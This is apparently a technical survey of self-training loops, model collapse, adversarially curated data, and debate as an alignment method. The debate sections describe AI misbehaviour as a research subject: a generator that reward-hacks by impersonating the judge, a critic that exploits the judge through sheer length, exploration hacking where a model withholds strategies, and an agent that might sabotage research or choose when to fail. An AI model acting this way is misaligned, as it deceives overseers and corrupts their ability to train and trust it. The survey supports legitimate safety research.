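The result shows that a few good rounds are weak evidence about the limit, because distillation alone can produce early gains. Real neural networks match the theory only approximately, however, and a successful amplification step adds information that self-distillation lacks. To check whether amplification is helping, a developer can compare the team with a single copy on questions with known answers before each distillation. If the team is no longer more accurate, any further gain has to come from the smoothing effect,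 which eventually does harm.

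## Retraining a model on its own selected outputs

To retrain a model on its own selected outputs, a developer samples many outputs, keeps only those that a person or a program prefers, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats. The selection adds new information to the loop, which retraining on everything the model produces, as in self-distillation, does not. Unlike DPO, this loop discards the rejected outputs instead of training against them. Expert iteration, the family that includes AlphaZero, adds a search that helps the model find better outputs to imitate.

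Models can also be retrained on their own selected outputs without anyone planning it. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four images for each request, and users enlarge the one they like best. The enlarged images have ended up in JourneyDB, a public dataset that developers can use to train new models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove that repeated retraining on such choices raises the users' average reward towards its maximum. Their theorem describes short runs better than most limit theorems about alignment training, and the loss of variety it predicts also appears within a few rounds.

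### The theorem

In each round, a user sees K outputs drawn independently from the current model π_t and picks output y with a probability proportional to e^(r(y)). For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then fits the next model to the picks. If the fit is exact,

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)·H(y)

H(y) = E[K·e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y₁)) + … + e^(r(y_{K−1})))]

where the expectation runs over the K − 1 competing outputs. H increases with the reward and averages 1, so every round raises the average reward unless all outputs already have the same one. Ferbach and colleagues also give a minimum for the gain. The average of e^r grows each round by at least

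((K − 1)/K)·Var(e^r)/e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. Progress is therefore fast while the outputs differ a lot in reward, and it stops when they no longer do. In the limit, the model gives only outputs with reward r*, in the same proportions as the starting model did, provided that the starting model gave them some positive probability.

The theorem assumes exact retraining, which means unlimited selected outputs and a model that can represent any distribution. It also assumes the users' preferences never change.

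When K is large, the update approaches π_t·e^r, rescaled to add up to one. After t rounds, the model is then the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/t. Iterative DPO with a moving reference accumulates rewards in the same way, but retraining on selected outputs doesn't require anyone to specify a reward or a penalty.

### Choosing the better of two

Suppose the user sees two outputs and always picks the better one. The pick falls outside the original top tenth only if both outputs do. Each round therefore squares the share of outputs outside the top tenth, which falls from 90% to 81%, 66%, 43% and then 19% over four rounds.

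| Round | From the original top tenth (%) | From the original top 1% (%) | From the original bottom half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 19 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 34 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 57 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 15 | 0.002 |

Four rounds have the same effect as one round of choosing the best of 16. If the top tenth of outputs all share one very high reward and the rest share a low one, the finite-time bound alone guarantees that the high-reward outputs grow from 10% of the total to at least 39% after four rounds. Growth is slower if users are less decisive. When they pick a top-tenth output over an ordinary one only 70% of the time, the share of top-tenth outputs reaches 32% after four rounds instead of 81%.

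Reaching the limit can still take many rounds. When K = 2, no output's probability can more than double in a round, and the top millionth of outputs would need 20 rounds to make up half of the total probability. A short run moves most of the probability to good outputs, but not to the best possible ones.

Variety disappears just as quickly. By the third round, the model almost never produces an output from the original bottom half. This does no harm if those outputs were simply bad, but the selection may also remove something users never meant to reject.

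Ferbach and colleagues show how this can happen with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images and trained on a selected 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images, as expected. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

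### Mixing in real data

Adding real data to every round prevents the collapse. If selected outputs make up a share a of the training data and a fixed reference distribution π_ref supplies the rest, the update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − a)·π_ref(y) + a·π_t(y)·H(y)

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r then stays above its value under π_ref. They also prove that the KL divergence from π_ref never exceeds log((1 − a)/(1 − aK)) if a is below 1/K. When users choose among four images (K = 4), this bound is therefore guaranteed only if more than three quarters of the data is real.

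Mixing in real data keeps retraining stable but removes most of the improvement. In the best-of-two example, if selected outputs make up a third of the data, the share from the top tenth rises from 10% to 16% in four rounds and never exceeds 17%. If they make up half, the share reaches 24% after four rounds and 32% in the limit. When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the classifier-confidence run with two thirds real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

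### ReST-EM on mathematics and code

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested the loop, which they called ReST-EM, on problems with checkable answers. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 64 programs for each of 2,342 tasks from APPS, a coding benchmark. They kept solutions that reached the right answer or passed the tests, up to ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. In each round, they fine-tuned the original PaLM 2 model, rather than the latest fine-tuned one, on the newest solutions.

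With a right-or-wrong reward, exact retraining would finish in one round. The new model would be the old one restricted to correct solutions, and selecting from it again would change nothing. Later rounds can help because real training is inexact, and because a problem contributes no data until the model solves it. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time. Then 32 samples have a 28% chance of including a correct solution, and 96 samples have a 62% chance. If training on other problems then raises the success rate to 5%, another 32 samples have an 81% chance.

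This may be why repeating the loop on MATH worked better than collecting more data at once. The largest model scored 41.0% on test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples per problem. But these differences are small, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure how much the scores vary. Most of the improvement on MATH came in the first round.

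On APPS, only the first round helped. In the second, scores fell on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate coding test. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has under a third as many training problems. Their theory guarantees that an exact round never lowers a certain bound on the chance of success. That bound covers the training problems, so test scores can still fall.

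The model's outputs stayed more varied than the best-of-two example would suggest. For every number of attempts tested, the fine-tuned model was more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once. Its advantage was usually largest with a single attempt. Restarting from the original model may have helped, since continuing from the latest model gave similar scores on APPS but substantially lower ones on HumanEval.

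### Longer runs and imperfect filters

Theorem proving suits this loop because the proof checker Lean can verify every attempt. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) describes a typical recipe. The model attempts 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements. The developers keep one valid proof per solved statement and retrain the base model on all the proofs collected so far.

Results differ on how soon the gains shrink. *OptProver* (2026) reports its largest gain in the first round and smaller ones after that. In *OProver* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 79.5% to 86.2%, 87.0% and then 91.8% on the MiniF2F benchmark over three rounds. A developer who stopped after the small gain in the second round would have missed nearly five points in the third. With only 244 test problems, though, each score has a sampling error of about two points.

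Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search …*, ran dozens of rounds of expert iteration on about three million statements. Progress stalled repeatedly. They attribute this to the model settling into a fixed style of proof and no longer finding new approaches. In response, they had the current model solve all the old problems again, kept only the most informative steps, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Scores dropped at first, then passed the previous peak. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 82.4% on MiniF2F, up from 73.0% for its predecessor. Since the checker made no mistakes, loss of variety is a more likely cause of these plateaus than a flawed reward.

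Most filters make mistakes, and those mistakes determine where the loop ends. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with a verifier that accepts only data points close to its own estimate of the parameters. If the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. The influence of the starting model shrinks by a fixed factor each round, but how fast sampling noise fades depends on how fast the number of samples grows. For an example without noise, suppose the true value is 0, the model starts at 3, the verifier's estimate is −1, and each round removes 30% of the distance to that estimate. The model moves to 1.8, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.04, so after four rounds retraining appears to have worked, but after ten the model is at −0.9, close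 to the verifier's wrong estimate.

Yi and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter language model to summarise news. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while scores in an unfiltered run stayed near their starting level. The conditions were favourable because the filtering relied on human-written summaries of the same articles. In a test on images of handwritten digits, performance plateaued early or declined when the verifiers were weaker.

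*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies filtered self-training to models that judge images and text. The first round improved scores by about 10% on average, and later rounds by about 3% each. The share of judgements that passed the filter grew from 19% to 43% by the fourth round.

The rate at which variety declines seems to depend on the model as well as the filter. *Break Step* (2026) runs the same loop on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, keeping 2,100 of 4,200 generated texts each round. Vocabulary narrowed fastest in Minitron-4B, Granite-3.3-2B and two StableLM models, more slowly in the Qwen models, and slowest in SmolLM2-1.7B. *No Model Required* (2026) cites earlier work in which sentence structure lost variety fastest and creative tasks were affected most.

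### Model collapse without selection

Repeatedly retraining a model on its own unselected outputs makes it worse, an effect known as model collapse. Random sampling is part of the cause. If a type of output makes up one in a thousand outputs, 1,000 samples have a 37% chance of containing none of that type. A model fitted exactly to samples without it would never produce it again.

This loss is permanent only if the new samples replace the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare replacing the data with adding to it, again in linear regression. With d parameters, T data points per round and noise variance σ², the test error after n fits, the first of them on real data, is

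σ²d/(T − d − 1)·n if each dataset replaces the last

σ²d/(T − d − 1)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the datasets accumulate

When datasets accumulate, the nth one makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error as the first dataset's noise did. The sum of these contributions never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first.

| Fits | Error if replaced | Error if accumulated |
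|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| Limit | infinite | 1.64 |

These figures are multiples of the first model's error. With 100 parameters and 10,000 data points, that error is about 1% of the noise variance, so four fits on replaced data would raise it to about 4%. Although the limits differ completely, the difference after a few rounds matters little unless data is scarce.

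Gerstgrasser and colleagues observed the same contrast when they trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. The loss on real text rose with every generation when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. Larger replacement datasets only slowed the rise. With an image model, the error rose even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when it was replaced. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even without collapse, a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

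Selection can turn such a loss into a gain. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a network trained on 10 million unchecked arithmetic answers from another model performed worse than that model, despite having 50 times as much training data. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

### Malicious choices

The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues also assumes that users choose by their true preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) let a share of users choose by a different reward, for instance because a competitor pays them to. The average true reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs, but it may fall if they are negatively correlated.

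Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and K = 2. If 70% of honest users prefer A and malicious users always pick B, the share of A grows only if fewer than 29% of users are malicious. This threshold rises to 47% if 95% of honest users prefer A, and falls to 9% if only 55% do. Malicious users can therefore overturn a nearly balanced preference much more easily than a strong one.

Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who preferred some classes to others. They reversed 20% of the preference labels, choosing the ones expected to do the most damage. The average true reward fell each round, and the model ended up producing mostly the least popular classes. When they reversed the same share at random, the reward rose slightly and then fluctuated. Adding real images moved the model back towards the real distribution but not towards what the users preferred, so this remedy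 for lost variety did not protect against the targeted reversals.

### Preferences that follow the model

People's tastes may also change with what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe each output by a list of features and users' preferences by weights on those features. After every round, the weights move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs. Without real data, the loop has an equilibrium for every possible output, in which the model produces only that output and users prefer it to everything else. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) instead covers users who disagree with each other but whose tastes stay fixed.

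A small initial advantage can decide which endpoint the retraining loop reaches. Suppose a model produces two styles of equal quality, and users like each style in proportion to how often they see it. Suppose also that users choose among many outputs, and their choices are as sharp as in Wei and colleagues' experiments. If 55% of the outputs start in style A, exact retraining raises that share to 67%, 92% and 99.9% in three rounds. If style A starts at 45%, it nearly disappears just as quickly. If preferences were fixed and the styles were equally good, the shares would not change.

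In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the model produced more than 95% airplanes by round 20 when simulated users initially preferred airplanes, and mostly cats when they initially preferred cats. But preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, so about 82% of the original weights remained after 20 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem predicts that fixed preferences would have led to much the same outcomes. A stronger test would start with users who have no favourite and a model that produces slightly more of one class.

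With enough real data, the loop again has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. At the experiment's settings, the proof guarantees this only if selected outputs make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. In the experiment, the classes stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds even when selected outputs made up a tenth.

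## Debate, where the safety argument rests on training to equilibrium

Retraining on selected outputs requires someone who can tell good outputs from bad, and debate is meant for questions where people can't do this unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training two copies of a model to argue in front of a human judge, who rewards the copy that gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that a liar would lose once both copies argued well, because the opponent could expose the lie. Like the Nash methods, debate training aims for the equilibrium of a game, but the debaters must also be honest at that equilibrium. Experiments show that debate training can help a weak judge, but none has established that the debaters reached an equilibrium.

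### Why honest argument should win

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model submits a large change to a program and a second claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces through the function, and the second disputes a single call to a library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is in use. A judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

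The formal claim concerns a polynomial-time judge, whose working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Given a written proof and no debate, such a judge can settle questions in the class NP. With debate and optimal play, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. If debaters can also cross-examine each other, the class grows to NEXP, where even checking a proof may take exponential time.

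This power comes from the debaters' foresight. If each of 20 turns offers ten possible statements, there are 10²⁰ possible debates, and the judge reads only one. If both debaters choose every statement with all possible replies in mind, that one debate leads to the same outcome as searching the whole tree of possible debates.

The theorem therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is always right about the small question at the end of the debate. It shows that honest play wins when both sides play perfectly, but not how many training steps a real model would need to play well enough.

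### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters with limited computing power also face the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose unplanned in early debate experiments. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong, and neither side can work out which. An honest opponent who has to challenge one step finds the flaw 1% of the time. Finding the flaw may be computationally intractable for any debater, in which case more training doesn't help.

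In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' revised version of debate, a prover breaks the claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a probability that seems too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step 99%. The prover doesn't know which step is false either, so it can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong. The conclusion also remains unproven, because at those probabilities the chance that all 100 steps hold could be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

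An honest prover with 100 true steps has the same difficulty, since each estimate is off by only one percentage point. The protocol therefore rejects correct arguments that depend on many steps being almost certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change its conclusion. An argument that needed only 51 of the 100 subclaims to be true would be much more stable. If each subclaim had a 99% probability of being true, the conclusion would hold with at least 98% probability.

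They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument and solvable subclaims can win. They also prove that an honest estimator using comparable compute can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable. Instability therefore reduces the number of useful answers but shouldn't produce false ones. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three additional co-authors found and corrected the error.

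The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best response. The proof fixes the prover before constructing the estimator. In training, both keep changing, so after few updates the estimator may not be a best response to the current prover, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

### Why start with the limit

In its 2025 research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a training process will meet some specification if it has "enough resources". These include training time, network capacity and the quality of human data. This definition is broader than the limits in earlier sections, because a developer can't improve human judgement just by training for longer.

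UK AISI wants such proofs because tests on current models may reveal too little about more capable ones, and full formal verification may be too hard. It also makes sense to study where training converges before studying how fast, because converging faster to a bad endpoint does harm, as it did for iterative DPO with wrong labels. Bad endpoints are a concern for debate too, since UK AISI expects that it won't converge to approximate honesty unless researchers solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

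The proof needs separate evidence that training converges. The proposed evidence includes diminishing returns from further training, tests for strategies the model has avoided, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made dishonest. Trial debates on questions with known answers would test the judges.

### The safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre. The agent might work for 12 hours and return a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

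The developer would have to defend four claims. The first is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. The second is that in any such equilibrium, at most a share ε′ of the model's answers are wrong. The third is that continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, ε, during deployment. The fourth is that the setting can tolerate an error rate of ε. The table shows how the steps behind these claims depend on convergence.

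| Step | Depends on convergence? | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| Debate training | Yes | The limit ε′ applies only near equilibrium, so the error rate is unknown |
| Exploration guarantee | Yes | Untried strategies may still earn much more reward |
| Answer to obfuscated arguments | Partly | The rules still apply, but a half-trained estimator may trust a flawed argument |
| Good human input | No | Judges make the same errors, though debaters have had less time to exploit them |
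| Continued training in deployment | Yes | The system starts real work with an unknown error rate |

The sketch contains no convergence rate for debate training, so we can't calculate an error after three rounds, or after three thousand. It does give a rate for deployment. If one decision can cost at most ρ, the developer retrains every k decisions, and the system makes T decisions, then the total loss is at most of order

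ρk√T + ρε′T

If k = 100 and we ignore constants, the first term alone exceeds the worst possible loss until T passes 10,000 decisions, and it falls to a tenth of that loss after a million. The second term, from errors that remain after the original training, never shrinks as a share of the worst possible loss.

This is why the sketch requires a setting where single errors are tolerable. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and needs five bad ones to sabotage a paper. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more bad actions. At a 1% error rate, 97% do. But UK AISI warns that an advanced model might choose when to fail. With the same 0.1% average, a model could sabotage up to 20% of runs by making five errors in each of them and none in the rest. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre partly to prevent coordination between runs,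 though they note that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

Good human input may be the hardest requirement, and it has little to do with convergence. Judges' random mistakes should average out, but systematic ones remain. A debater could also use a word in two senses in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. Conversely, a true claim might rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument.

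### Strategies the model never tries

If the policy never tries the honest strategy, reinforcement learning gives it no reason to adopt it, even if honesty would win every debate.

Suppose a critic wins 90% of its debates when it points out the real flaw in an answer and 50% when it quibbles. The table shows the result of training the critic by policy gradient from different starting policies, with exact gradients and a step size of 1.

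| Honest critiques at the start | Updates until half are honest | Honest critiques after 256 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 17 | 99% |
| 1% | about 137 | 99% |
| 0.01% | about 12,500 | 0.0102% |
| 0% | never | 0% |

The best policy is the same in every row. With real samples, the third row's 256 batches of 128 debates would contain about three honest critiques, and noise could easily outweigh their effect.

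A model might also avoid a strategy on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this could leave a model dangerous even if every policy with the highest reward is safe. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward in this way. One possible test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back good arguments. But if the opponent is a copy that avoids the same arguments, the reward could hold steady even though both are holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

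Brown, Kirch and colleagues measured how slowly training can correct such avoidance. They started with a critic that tended to accept false answers on one topic, even though it knew the right ones. Correct verdicts earned the most reward under every simulated judge, so the best policy was the same for all of them. Even with a perfect judge, the critic was still improving after 6,380 steps, long after an ordinary critic had levelled off. Weaker judges slowed the recovery further. A theorem about the best policy would have been correct here, but a developer who stopped after a few hundred steps would have seen little progress towards that policy.

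### Experiments that train the debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training debaters made judges more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They used a form of DPO and assigned each debater a side, so some had to defend wrong answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answer. They used reinforcement learning to train one Gemini model in two roles. The generator solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic wrote a short attack on the solution. A weaker, frozen judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

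When the judge read the solution alone, the generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

The two-point gain is modest and comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty. The lack of a decline matters more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

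This experiment also comes closest to testing convergence. A steady win rate between the current generator and critic is weak evidence of convergence, since both could be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore paired each version of the generator with slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the generator at about 40%, with no clear cycling. But the comparisons covered only versions that training had produced, 5% of the run apart, so they would miss a winning strategy that neither role had tried, and possibly a slow cycle.

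Play at the stable point was also not fully honest. The critic gained nothing by conceding that a solution was right, so it learned to attack almost every time, even when it was told to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is the default outcome unless developers restrict the players. If the players can exploit the judge, training closer to equilibrium could make the result worse.

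In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in the prover and estimator roles on reading-comprehension questions. They report that the models settled into degenerate strategies, and conclude that equilibrium incentives "do not reliably translate into learnable equilibria". They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives and gradient-based training, not just to insufficient scale. But their models had only a billion parameters, and training lasted at most 100 iterations, with the prover updated every fifth one. Since the prover received no more than 20 updates, the experiment can't establish whether models are unable to learn the game or training stopped too soon.

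It is also unclear how much of debate's benefit depends on equilibrium. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used prompted models with no debate training. Adding a critic improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment in which optimising the critic through self-play added little, but in their own preliminary tests a frozen critic did no better than no critic.

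All these judges were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that results could be better with human judges. That would help the safety case only if the simulated human judges it relies on could also correct their judgments through debate.

### Whether an equilibrium result can vouch for a training run

One commenter on UK AISI's post about the safety case doubts that a developer would ever know when training had gone far enough, because more reinforcement learning would probably always produce a stronger debater. Diminishing returns are weak evidence of equilibrium, because small gains can add up. If every doubling of training produced a debater that beat its predecessor 55% of the time, and the gains accumulated as in the Bradley–Terry model, ten doublings would produce one that beat the original 88% of the time.

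The same commenter argues that fully solving exploration hacking would be almost as hard as solving alignment, since it would mean getting a model to reveal anything it knows that people could verify. Buhl and colleagues consider the problem more tractable than detecting hidden goals, because the developer only has to show that the model isn't forgoing substantial reward. That target is clearer, but this doesn't address the commenter's point about difficulty.

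Another commenter expects superhuman debaters to compete at manipulating the judge instead of converging to honesty. One of the sketch's authors replied that they were also unsure and wanted to see experiments. They thought breaking a debate into subclaims would help, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't hide it among other claims.

Buhl and colleagues concede much of the wider objection. Their main evidence that training can find the equilibrium is that computers can solve tabular Stackelberg games efficiently. They call this evidence weak because debate between language models isn't tabular, and they warn that the constants may be bad. They hope for theorems that cover realistic training methods. Until then, they would combine the guarantee with tests of the model's behaviour and evidence from its internals. If debate training stopped early, the equilibrium argument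 would not apply to the model, but a developer could still learn something about it from those tests and that evidence.
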